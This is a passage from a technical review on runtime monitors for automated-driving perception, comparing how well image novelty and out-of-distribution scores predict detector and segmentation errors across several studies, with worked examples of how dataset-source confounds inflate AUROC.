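A score that recognises degraded images helps predict errors only if the degradation affects the detector. In the manifold study, Becker and colleagues examined this for YOLOv10-m by applying 24 kinds of degradation at five levels each to the COCO validation set, which gave 120 altered versions. For each version, they computed the score's AUROC for distinguishing altered from clean images and the detector's relative loss of mAP.

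The kinds and levels of damage that are easiest to recognise are mostly those that reduce the detector's accuracy the most (Spearman's coefficient 0.85, Kendall's 0.65). Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely values follow a straight line, was only 0.41, partly because AUROC cannot rise above 1. Even the lightest JPEG compression reached 0.996, so stronger compression could barely raise it.

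This compares whole datasets, like the comparison between PSNR and mIoU for segmentation. The 120 versions are also not independent, since they contain only 24 kinds of damage, and the manifold was trained on degradations of the same family.

The score tracked severity less consistently on the other 19 kinds of corruption, whose exact forms were not used in training. For 7 of them, the average score tended to fall as the corruption became stronger. For Gaussian noise, Spearman's coefficient between severity and average score was −0.9. Noisy images still scored far higher than clean ones, so a monitor would flag them. But a monitor that ranked noisy images by score might rate the noisiest as the most reliable, although detection accuracy generally falls as corruption gets stronger.

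The study of detector behaviour by Becker and colleagues shows how much the effect on a detector varies between corruptions. They used YOLOv10-Nano, a small detector, and counted only its detections of people. The test had 1,650 COCO photographs, each in its clean form and with 17 kinds of corruption at the three strongest levels. The detector's accuracy is given as F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

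F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The table combines these results with the AUROC of the degradation manifold for the same corruptions, averaged over the same three levels. F1 is computed at a confidence threshold of 0.264, the best value for clean validation images. The last column shows the best threshold for each corruption.

| Corruption | AUROC of the manifold | F1 | Best threshold |
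|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Speckle noise | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Snow | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Shot noise | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Pixelation | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

F1 ranges from 0.44 to 0.67 across the three kinds of noise, although all three make an image look grainy. Part of this range may come from the severity scales, because level 4 of one noise may not be as strong as level 4 of another. Snow and speckle noise look quite different but have nearly the same F1 and the same best threshold.

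Becker and colleagues also compared how recall, precision and false detections change with the threshold under each corruption. Whether two corruptions belonged to the same family, such as blur or noise, poorly predicted whether they affected the detector similarly (AUROC about 0.55). Of 84 pairs from different families, five had approximately the same effect. The count depends heavily on the similarity measure, and another reasonable measure gave zero.

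The manifold separates both foggy images and images with Gaussian noise from clean ones almost perfectly, but the detector performs well in fog and badly with noise. Across all 17 corruptions, the ranking by AUROC still agrees fairly well with the ranking by lost F1 (Spearman's coefficient is 0.82), although the two studies used different detectors. However, most of the AUROC values lie between 0.99 and 1, so small differences in AUROC correspond to large differences in object-detection accuracy.

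Becker and colleagues also trained a monitor that uses the detector's features for one image to predict recall, precision and the number of false detections at every threshold. They trained it to match curves they had measured on labelled images, one for each kind of corruption, so it learned from the detector's errors as well as its inputs. The predicted precision-recall curves had an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a single average curve used for every image.

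The monitor predicts how well the detector works under a condition, such as strong blur, rather than on an individual image. When Becker and colleagues replaced the thresholds for single images with one average threshold per corruption, F1 was just as good. The monitor can estimate that a detector misses many people in blurred images, but this result is no evidence that it can identify the blurred images with the most missed people. It can also be inaccurate on corruptions missing from its training data. When the researchers left out glass blur, the monitor's error on glass blur was 0.161, compared with 0.099 for the fixed average curve.

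### Image quality and missed pedestrians

Of the three studies from 2026, only *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) plots a whole-image score against errors image by image. It computes 12 simple properties of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of very dark pixels, and fits a normalizing flow to these properties on the Berkeley DeepDrive training images. The flow gives each new image a log-likelihood *L*.

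*L* measures how similar an image is to the training images, although Kees and colleagues call a high value good image quality. If every training image were slightly blurred, a sharp image could get a low likelihood. The negative of *L* is therefore an input-level novelty score that depends mostly on the condition of the image and little on what the image shows.

In a test on five images, the likelihood responded to all six kinds of artificial damage, including darkness, dirt on the lens and lens flare. A flow on features from ResNet-18, a small ImageNet network, could not reliably detect any of them. Keser and colleagues had much better results with a larger ImageNet network on synthetic fog and rain, so the failure may be specific to ResNet-18 or to these kinds of damage.

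For the main experiment, Kees and colleagues trained two detectors, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based DETR, on Berkeley DeepDrive to find only pedestrians. They matched boxes to pedestrians at an IoU of 0.5 and kept boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7. They then computed recall and precision for each image, which avoids the problems of mAP on single images.

YOLO's recall fell as the likelihood fell, so it missed a larger share of the pedestrians in images that looked less like the training data. Its precision stayed high. Averaged over all images, precision was 0.996, meaning almost every box was on a real pedestrian. Average recall was 0.428, so the detector missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image.

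This combination is dangerous because a missed pedestrian leaves no box for another sensor to check, as a false detection would, and the boxes that the detector does output look trustworthy. When an image has a low likelihood, a planner should therefore not treat the absence of pedestrian boxes as evidence of a clear road. Not every detector has this high precision. DETR found more pedestrians, with an average recall of 0.605, but its average precision was only 0.366.

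The result is the most direct support in these studies for using a novelty score to predict detection errors, but its strength is hard to judge. Kees and colleagues plot the trend but report no correlation coefficient. They also do not state how many images they tested or whether they had altered any of them, so it is unclear whether the trend reflects natural variation. The likelihood may be low mainly at night, when pedestrians are harder to see. In that case the score would partly measure darkness, and a test on daytime images alone could show whether it still predicts errors.

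They also put the score to use by lowering the detector's confidence threshold on images with a low likelihood:

threshold = ½ · tanh(0.15 · (*L* − 33)) + ½, but at most 0.7

An image with *L* = 33 gets a threshold of 0.5, and one with *L* = 23 gets a threshold of about 0.05. When *L* is above roughly 36, the threshold stays at 0.7. Since 33 is close to the median *L* of the training images, the system becomes more cautious on at least about half of ordinary images, rather than only on unusual ones.

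With this rule, YOLO's average recall rose from 0.428 to 0.474 and its precision fell from 0.996 to 0.984. Recall rose on 377 images, while precision fell on 25 and rose on two. For DETR, recall rose from 0.605 to 0.627 and precision fell from 0.366 to 0.349.

However, a lower threshold raises recall on almost any set of images, and a precision of 0.996 suggests that 0.7 was stricter than necessary. Kees and colleagues did not compare their rule with a single lower threshold for all images. Becker and colleagues made that comparison for their monitor on corrupted COCO images. The threshold chosen on clean images gave an average F1 of 0.641, a single lower threshold gave 0.654, and the monitor's individual thresholds gave 0.660. About two thirds of the improvement was therefore possible without any information about the individual image. If the same were true of the pedestrian detectors, the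 likelihood would account for only part of the gain in recall.

### Real weather, night and different streets

Artificial corruption leaves the objects in an image unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from the damage, whereas real rain coincides with different traffic, different light and fewer people on the street. Real rain is also less uniform than a computed effect and harder to recognise.

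In the manifold study, Becker and colleagues tested their score on images of heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog from three driving datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91, and from 0.72 to 0.97 when synthetic weather was added to the training. The bad weather in these images was obvious. For Berkeley DeepDrive, for example, the team had checked the images labelled as rainy and removed those in which only the road was wet. On light snow, the score without weather training did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51. All these figures measure how well the score identifies bad weather, and the study doesn't report detection errors for the real weather images.

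The other study by Becker and colleagues measured how real conditions affect a detector. They ran YOLOv10-Nano, trained on COCO, on Berkeley DeepDrive images and calculated the distance between its response curves for vehicles in different weather and light. Two sets of images from the same condition differed by up to 0.44, so distances of about this size may be due to chance.

| Condition | Distance from clear daytime |
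|---|---|
| Overcast, day | 0.41 |
| Snow, day | 0.42 |
| Rain, day | 0.50 |
| Snow, night | 1.77 |
| Clear, night | 1.88 |
| Rain, night | 2.36 |

Daytime rain and snow hardly changed the detector's behavior, while darkness changed it a great deal. For vehicles at least 64 pixels tall, the distances for rain and snow were slightly above the chance level, so these conditions may have a small effect on how the detector handles nearby vehicles. The distance for fog was 1.53, but this is a rough estimate because there were only 130 foggy training images.

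A monitor that recognises rain would therefore give many daytime warnings when the detector's behaviour had changed little. The manifold, for instance, separated heavy rain in Berkeley DeepDrive from clear weather with an AUROC of 0.89 after weather training. The two results cover somewhat different images, because the behaviour study kept every image labelled as rainy, including those with little visible rain. Very heavy rain could still cause many errors.

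The kind of street had a clearer effect than daytime rain. In daylight, the distance between city streets and highways was 1.14, about four times the chance level for that comparison. Highways have more distant traffic, and 82% of vehicles in the highway images are less than 32 pixels tall, compared with 70% in the city images. Some of the difference in the detector's behaviour must come from the size and number of objects, which an image-quality score is not designed to measure.

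Becker and colleagues then trained their behaviour monitor on six natural conditions, covering city, highway and residential streets by day and by night. For vehicles, the monitor's predicted curves had an average error of 0.031, compared with 0.068 for a fixed average curve. A version that used only image brightness had an error of 0.037, achieving about 85% of the monitor's improvement over the fixed curve. For people, brightness alone achieved nearly 80% of the monitor's improvement. On city streets at night, the fixed curve was more accurate for people than the monitor, with an error of 0.021 compared with 0.037.

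The benefit for detection was also small. Using the monitor to choose the confidence threshold raised F1 by 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people, while the same approach had raised it by 0.020 on artificially corrupted photographs.

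## Where novelty and error come apart

In the segmentation and detection studies, scores that were good at detecting unfamiliar images were often poor at predicting errors on single images. This gap has three causes. An image's novelty does not determine whether the model makes errors on it, so even a perfect novelty score would mispredict errors on some images. Real scores also miss some kinds of novelty. And in a test that mixes datasets, a score can do well by separating the datasets.

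### What a perfect novelty monitor would get wrong

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope of *f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here Ω(*x*) is the correct answer for input *x*, and the network's scope is the set of inputs for which its output matches Ω(*x*). An ideal error monitor rejects every input outside the scope, while an ideal OOD monitor rejects every input from outside the training distribution. Changing the network's parameters can change its scope but not the training distribution, which depends only on the data.

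They brightened images in steps, and the results show how far novelty and error can differ. Their network, a ResNet-34, sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes and is right on 93.7% of the original test images. Suppose a tester mixes equal numbers of original and brightened images, and a perfect OOD monitor rejects all the brightened ones and none of the originals. The accuracies in the table are measured, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

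| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of rejected images that are wrong | Share of wrong images that are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62% | 91% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five rejected answers are correct, and a quarter of the errors are still accepted. Better OOD detection could not improve these figures, because this monitor already detects every brightened image.

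Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect monitor in 54 scenarios, which combined 27 unfamiliar datasets with two network designs. The familiar images came from CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each of these, three unfamiliar datasets contained unknown classes, three contained artificially altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to make the network fail. In most scenarios, the perfect OOD monitor missed a substantial share of the network's errors. Even for unknown classes, it typically missed more than 7% of them (median recall below 0.93). For altered and adversarial images, recall was lower still, and the network had correctly classified many of the images the monitor rejected.

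They also compared six real monitors, first on recognising OOD data and then on finding errors, and the two comparisons favoured different monitors. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the feature values of the training images and rejects any input that falls outside them. It found the largest share of errors but not of OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one. However, the other five monitors used the thresholds that gave the best F1, which a developer could not know in advance, so the thresholds may explain part of the difference in recall.

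A monitor can predict errors slightly better when developers fit it only to training images that the network classifies correctly. The ResNet-34 misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all of them treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

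These experiments used small images of single objects and only artificial covariate shifts, so the percentages do not transfer to driving. The argument still applies to driving because it depends only on the two definitions.

### Whether unknown classes are an exception

A defender of OOD monitors could reply that the two targets coincide for unknown classes, since the network is bound to be wrong about them and every rejection is correct. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and the precision of their perfect monitor was indeed 1 for unknown classes. But the monitor still accepts every familiar image that the network gets wrong. If a share *q* of the inputs belongs to unknown classes and the network fails on a share *e* of the familiar inputs,

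recall = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) · *e*)

With an error rate of 5% on familiar inputs, recall is 0.95 if half of all inputs are unknown objects, but only 0.17 if one input in a hundred is an unknown object. A recall of around 0.9 is possible only because unfamiliar images are common in the test sets. They would be rare on an ordinary drive.

The reply's other claim, that every rejection is correct, also fails for driving images. A detector, unlike a classifier, gives many answers per image, so it may still find every car and pedestrian correctly when a kangaroo stands beside the road. If the annotators drew no box around the kangaroo and the detector outputs none either, the measured error is zero. A high novelty score would then count as a false warning in the test, even though the driving system needs to know about the animal. Because a test of error prediction can penalise a monitor for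 detecting unknown objects well, developers who want this ability should treat it as a separate task with its own labels.

### Novelty and error for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction between novelty and error on an aviation object detector, a small YOLOv5 network that has to find the runway in images of a landing approach. The test set has 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways, none of which appear in the training images. The detector is wrong on an image if it misses the runway or outputs a box that does not match it at a strict IoU threshold of 0.7.

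Their input-level monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of them lies at the extremes of the training distribution. A second, model-based monitor draws boxes around the features of correct training detections and rejects detections whose features fall outside them. The table gives the share of wrong and correct images that each monitor rejected, calculated from the published rates.

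| Test images | Images with an error | Input-level: wrong rejected | Input-level: correct rejected | Model-based: wrong rejected | Model-based: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On unaltered images, the input-level monitor rejected images the detector got wrong and images it got right at almost the same rate, so its rejections were hardly better than random. Frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the share of images with a detector error, yet the monitor still rejected 19% of all images, the same as without blur. With mild noise, the monitor rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right on two thirds of them. Dario and colleagues consider such a high rejection rate acceptable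 because these corruptions are rare in practice.

The model-based monitor was more selective on unaltered images, where it rejected images the detector got wrong more than twice as often as those it got right. With strong noise, it rejected correct images more often than wrong ones, probably because it checks only the boxes the detector outputs and has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway completely.

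A score based on four simple image properties is a weak example of a novelty score, and richer features might do better on the unaltered images. They would not remove the problem with mild noise, because the noise is unfamiliar and a better novelty score should flag it too.

### Features that do not show what is unfamiliar

A score can also fail to detect that an input is novel. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is unavoidable for scores taken from a network trained only to separate known classes. Such training rewards features that distinguish the known classes from one another, but not features that would distinguish those classes from something else.

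In one demonstration, a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because traits such as fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

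Larger networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar images (ImageNet photographs) and unfamiliar ones (photographs of other kinds of object), an advantage that no real monitor has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

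The features may also contain the information needed to detect a shift, but among many unrelated dimensions that add variation to a distance computed over all of them. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made the distance worse at recognising others. Developers therefore cannot know which directions to keep unless they know what kind of unfamiliar input, such as fog or a kangaroo, the car will meet.

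Scores based on class probabilities have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about the label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that could each supply the correct label, so networks are uncertain about them even though they come from the training distribution. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

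### Why a better density model can be a worse monitor

Density models, such as Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows, estimate how common an input is in the training data. Li and colleagues object that this is only half of what a monitor needs. If *p*(*x*) is the density of familiar inputs and *q*(*x*) the density of unfamiliar ones, Bayes' rule gives

odds that *x* is unfamiliar ∝ *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

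A density model estimates *p*, the distribution of familiar images, and contains no information about *q*, the distribution of unfamiliar ones. In a one-dimensional example, a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. A perfect model of the familiar images assigns −1 and 1 the same density and therefore the same novelty. Yet the odds that an image is unfamiliar are about 55 times as high at 1 as at −1.

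This perfect model has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar images far to the left of zero assigns higher novelty scores to larger values, and its AUROC is 0.92. If the unfamiliar images were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. Without knowing *q*, a developer cannot tell which errors in the density model would raise its AUROC.

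Fitting familiar data and detecting unfamiliar data also conflict with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to ResNet-50 features of ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. At each step, the model fitted the familiar images worse but became better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those that fitted better were not consistently better at detecting unfamiliar images.

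Density also depends on how the data are expressed. Suppose a feature *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value is equally familiar. If a developer stores *x*² instead, which contains the same information, the density at *x* = 0.1 becomes nine times the density at *x* = 0.9. An image with *x* = 0.9 now gets a higher novelty score than one with *x* = 0.1, although neither image has changed. The ratio *q*/*p* would stay the same, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

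Researchers added noise to close-up photographs of textures and gave them to a large diffusion model trained to restore noisy ImageNet images. The model had never trained on the textures but often restored them accurately, so its reconstruction loss failed to mark them as unfamiliar. Autoencoders were already known to have this problem.

### Which of these limits apply to driving images

Feature overlap affects model-based scores most directly. A segmentation network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a kangaroo, just as the small network didn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog. This fits the results for generated objects in Cityscapes scenes, where the energy and nearest-neighbour scores from such a network did no better than guessing. Foundation models learn from much broader data, so the three-class experiment exaggerates their weakness.

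The objections to density apply to every flow and Gaussian mixture used as a driving monitor, including those fitted to foundation-model features. Keser and colleagues chose the number of clusters by how well the mixture fitted the training images, with a penalty for complexity. This choice may not give the best monitor, by Li and colleagues' argument.

Suppose half of the training images show very similar views of a motorway, and the other half show city streets that vary widely. Each particular city street is then rare, so a density score may rate ordinary streets as more novel than any motorway view. If the detector also misses more objects in cities because cities contain more objects, the novelty score will correlate with error even though city streets are familiar as a group.

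One of the criticisms matters little when the goal is to predict errors. Uncertainty about the label may be a good sign of a mistake even though it is a poor sign of novelty. If a segmentation network gives a pixel nearly equal probabilities for "person" and "rider", the label it picks may well be wrong, even on an ordinary street. A score can therefore do badly on the tests of Li and colleagues and still be a useful error monitor.

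Their paper also points out that developers want networks to be unaffected by mild changes in appearance. The better a network copes with haze, the less its outputs should change in haze, which makes them less useful for detecting haze. This is not a problem for an error monitor, which doesn't need to give a warning when the network copes.

### A score that recognised the dataset

Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, describe a novelty score that seemed to work very well until they tested it within a single dataset. They wanted to find driving clips that deserve a person's attention, such as those showing reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. These clips don't necessarily cause perception errors, because a detector may process reckless overtaking perfectly. However, the flaw in their first test could also affect a study of errors.

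The score uses V-JEPA 2, a large network that Meta trained on unlabelled video. Pavuluri and colleagues kept this network fixed and hid half of the patches in short pieces of each clip. They trained a second, small network on nuScenes clips to predict the features of the complete piece from those of the partly hidden piece. The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual features, averaged over the clip, so clips that are harder to predict score higher.

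They measured success by the average precision of the ranked list of clips. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of review-worthy clips in the test.

| Test | Clips worth review | Routine clips | Average precision | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several datasets | 13 Waymo, 9 Berkeley DeepDrive, 10 nuScenes | 32 nuScenes | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| nuScenes only | 20 | 63 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

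Both tests used the same trained network. In the mixed test, 22 of the 32 clips worth review came from other datasets, while all the routine clips came from nuScenes. The score separated the other datasets from nuScenes with an AUROC of 0.965, averaging 0.103 on the other datasets and 0.027 on nuScenes. A score that ranked every clip from another dataset first and ordered the nuScenes clips at random would have an expected average precision of about 0.90, so the result of 0.89 is no evidence that the score detected anything beyond a clip's source.

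Training on five times as much video did not help, and average precision within nuScenes was 0.28. The features did contain useful information, since a classifier that used them and was trained on labelled clips reached 0.50.

With only 20 clips worth review, the nuScenes test is too small to rule out a weak link between novelty and review value. Pavuluri and colleagues also tested just one video network with one way of hiding patches, and they averaged the features over each clip, which can dilute the signal from brief or small events. The result is strong evidence that their mixed test was misleading, but much weaker evidence against novelty scores in general.

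### How easily networks recognise a source

Other work suggests that the problem is widespread. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network correctly identified which of three large photograph collections a new image came from 84.7% of the time. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) cites a study that used the same kind of test to measure bias in datasets for autonomous vehicles.

Part of the signal comes from the camera and the image file. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 vision networks and found traces of file compression, sharpening, resizing and camera type in their features. They covered 95% of each photograph to hide its content, then trained a simple classifier on the features to identify the camera's manufacturer. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. For networks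 trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, the classifier's accuracy was always above 20% and sometimes above 30%.

These traces also affect similarity between whole photographs. For one CLIP network, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or conventional, compared with 54% for a DINOv2 network. Several driving monitors measure novelty in CLIP features, so a new camera could raise their scores even if the streets were the same.

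Scene content also differs between sources. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a network identified the source of 61.9% of images when it saw only boxes marking the objects in them. The source would therefore still be recognisable if every dataset used the same camera.

### Two domains with different error rates

A novelty score can appear to predict errors when it only separates images by domain. Suppose a test contains 1,000 images from each of two domains, and the perception network fails on 10% of the images from domain A and 40% of those from domain B. The score has the same low value for every image from A and the same high value for every image from B.

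| Domain | Novelty score | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 100 | 900 |
| B | High | 400 | 600 |

To compute the AUROC, the tester compares each of the 500 failures with each of the 1,500 successes, which makes 750,000 pairs:

- In 360,000 pairs, the failure is from B and the success from A, so the failure correctly has the higher score.
- In 60,000 pairs, the failure is from A and the success from B, so the failure wrongly has the lower score.
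- In 330,000 pairs, both images are from the same domain and have the same score, which counts as half.

The AUROC is (360,000 + 165,000) / 750,000, or 0.70. Within each domain it is 0.50, the same as guessing.

A similar calculation covers scores that also vary within the domains. If every image from B still scores higher than every image from A, and the AUROC within each domain is *a*, then

overall AUROC = 0.48 + 0.44 · *a*

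A score with *a* = 0.30, which ranks images within each domain much worse than guessing, would still have an overall AUROC of 0.61. This could happen in practice, since on the simulated Synthia streets, better reconstructions went with lower accuracy among the unfamiliar images. If the unfamiliar domain is the easier one, recognizing which domain an image comes from lowers the score's AUROC. KITTI, for example, had the worst reconstructions of five image sets but far from the worst segmentation accuracy. If the error rates of A and B were exchanged, the score that depends only on the domain would have an AUROC of 0.30.

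The overall AUROC also depends on the share of test images from each domain. If only 5% of the images came from B, the same score and error rates would give an AUROC of 0.57.

A score that only distinguishes domains is still useful when a car moves between them and can adjust its behaviour for the whole domain. If A is daytime and B is night, the system could drive more slowly whenever the score is high. If it stopped relying on the network in B, the error rate on the remaining images would fall from 25% to 10%, but the system would discard half of all images. A developer could also use the score to decide where to collect and label more data. However, a clock or a light sensor might identify the domain just as well with less computation.

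The score is useless for choosing between images from the same domain. In a car that drives only at night, it would trigger a warning for every image or for none.

### Tests that separate error from source

The most direct remedy is to test within domains, computing the AUROC or rank correlation separately for each dataset, city or weather condition. If a domain has too few failures for a stable result, testers can combine domains but count only the pairs in which the failure and the success come from the same domain. In the example with A and B, this leaves 330,000 pairs and an AUROC of 0.50. Testers can also report how well a score based only on the source would do, as a baseline for the mixed test. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend taking both positive and negative examples from every source, so that the label can't be inferred from the source alone.

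One dataset can still contain several domains; nuScenes, for example, includes footage from Boston and Singapore. Testers can control for these differences by matching images on scene content. For each image on which the network failed, they choose one on which it succeeded, with the same road type and lighting and a similar number and size of objects. They then count how often the image with the failure has the higher novelty score. A result near 50% would mean that the score adds no information about errors beyond what those properties provide.

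If darkness both makes images novel and causes the errors, matching for darkness removes a link between novelty and error that a monitor could legitimately use. Testers should therefore match for properties that the car can determine more easily in another way, such as the time of day or the type of road on its map, and report the unmatched result as well.

To isolate the effect of the camera, testers need images of the same scenes from different cameras. Ramos and colleagues took 730 such pairs of photographs, with one image from a smartphone and the other from an older digital camera. A carmaker could do the same by mounting two cameras side by side. If the novelty score differs between the two images but the detector's errors do not, the difference in score comes from the camera.

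Tests should include both artificial and natural shifts, since artificial ones isolate the effect of degrading the input and natural ones are closer to what a car encounters on the road. For natural shifts, recording the same route in different conditions at least keeps the streets the same.

Finally, developers have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the monitored model. As Guérin and colleagues note, a network with different parameters is likely to have a different scope, and so a different ideal monitor. Suppose developers retrain the network in the two-domain example after adding many images from B to its training set, and its error rate falls from 40% to 5% in B but stays at 10% in A. If they leave the novelty score unchanged, it still separates A from B perfectly, but its AUROC for failures drops from 0.70 to 0.41 because the images with the highest scores are now those on which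 the network makes the fewest errors.

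## Comparing novelty scores with predictors trained on errors

A novelty monitor takes computing time and gives false warnings, so it is worth having only if it finds failures that other signals miss. One such signal is the confidence values that the monitored model already outputs. Developers can get others by disturbing the model slightly and checking whether its outputs change, or by training an error predictor, which learns from examples of the model's successes and failures.

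### The monitored model's own uncertainty

Confidence values require no extra computation, but Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman caution in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that the values may not be realistic.

In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Its accuracy fell by more than 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. Confidence was therefore a bad estimate of accuracy, but it was still a fairly good warning signal, because its rank correlation with error was about 0.84.

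Scores designed for OOD detection can be worse than plain confidence at finding errors. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the energy and maximum-logit scores were worse than confidence on three of four video action recognition datasets.

Monte Carlo dropout gives a better estimate of uncertainty at a higher cost. It runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of internal values set to zero, and measures how much the answers differ. For segmentation, Vogt and colleagues use five runs and count the votes for each pixel. If *v*ᵢ is the share of votes for class *i*, and *v*ₘₐₓ is the largest share, the pixel's uncertainty is

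*u* = 1 − exp(*v*ₘₐₓ) / (sum of exp(*v*ᵢ) over the classes with votes)

If all five runs give "road", *u* is 0. If three give "person" and two give "rider", *u* is 1 − 1.82/(1.82 + 1.49), or 0.45. An image's uncertainty is the average of *u* over its pixels.

In a test on real Berkeley DeepDrive images, Spearman's coefficient between uncertainty and error on individual images was 0.68 by day, 0.77 at night and 0.68 at dawn for a network trained only on daytime images. For a network trained only in clear weather, it was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. Each figure covers one condition, so differences between conditions, such as day and night, cannot explain the correlations.

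This correlation is much stronger than the one Sämann and Gross found for reconstruction error on simulated streets. However, the two studies used different data, and Vogt and colleagues did not test a novelty score on their images. Scene content may also explain part of the correlation, because crowded images have more object edges, where both uncertainty and errors tend to be high.

Five runs per image may be too slow for a car, so Vogt and colleagues propose doing a single run per frame and counting votes over consecutive frames. Movement in the scene then adds to the disagreement between votes. At 30 frames a second, average uncertainty rose from 0.033 to 0.065 when they counted votes over nine frames instead of three.

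### Stability of the detected boxes

Yang and colleagues measure box stability by applying the same kind of disturbance to object detection. They match the boxes from a normal run with those from a run with dropout for the best overall fit, then average the IoU of the matched pairs.

Suppose the detector at the junction outputs the same box for the van in both runs, but the cyclist's box moves by a fifth of its width. The two IoUs are 1 and 0.67, so the stability is 0.83. If the detector misses the pedestrian in both runs, there is no box to compare, so the score does not change. A false box on a litter bin raises the score if it stays in the same place.

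These blind spots matter less when the aim is to estimate accuracy on a whole dataset. Yang and colleagues predicted the detector's mAP on each of ten vehicle datasets, using a straight line fitted between stability and mAP on altered images from the other nine. They compared stability with the Fréchet distance, a novelty score for a whole dataset that measures how far its features are from those of the training set.

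| Average error of the predicted mAP, in percentage points | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Best score based on confidence | 4.46 | 3.42 | 4.67 |
| Fréchet distance | 7.02 | 3.76 | 5.23 |

Box stability was a clearly better predictor than novelty for vehicles, but only slightly better for pedestrians. Yang and colleagues found the correlation between stability and accuracy on individual images "a little weak". Stability can therefore help developers decide which city needs new labels, but there is little evidence that it can warn a car of errors on a particular image.

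Another method alters the image instead of the network. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares the bounding boxes predicted for several altered versions of each image and reports over 90% agreement with standard accuracy measures on KITTI and Open Images.

Agreement between boxes can also accompany worse detection, however. A detector usually produces many overlapping candidate boxes and keeps the one with the highest confidence. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) measures how closely the discarded candidates match the final box, and finds that a closer match goes with lower mAP. It attributes this to the detector repeatedly concentrating on a region that contains no object.

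### How error predictors learn from failures

To train an error predictor, developers run the finished detector on annotated images that were not in its training set. They compare its boxes with the annotations, give each image a failure label, and train a small network to predict the label from signals available in the car.

In a 2020 study of single frames, Rahman and colleagues counted the images with the lowest mAP as failures. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 60% of a dataset and the error predictor on another 20%, then tested both on the rest. The predictor's inputs were the mean, maximum and standard deviation over the image of each channel in the last layer of the detector's feature extractor. With the smaller of two detectors, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.90 on KITTI and 0.82 on Berkeley DeepDrive.

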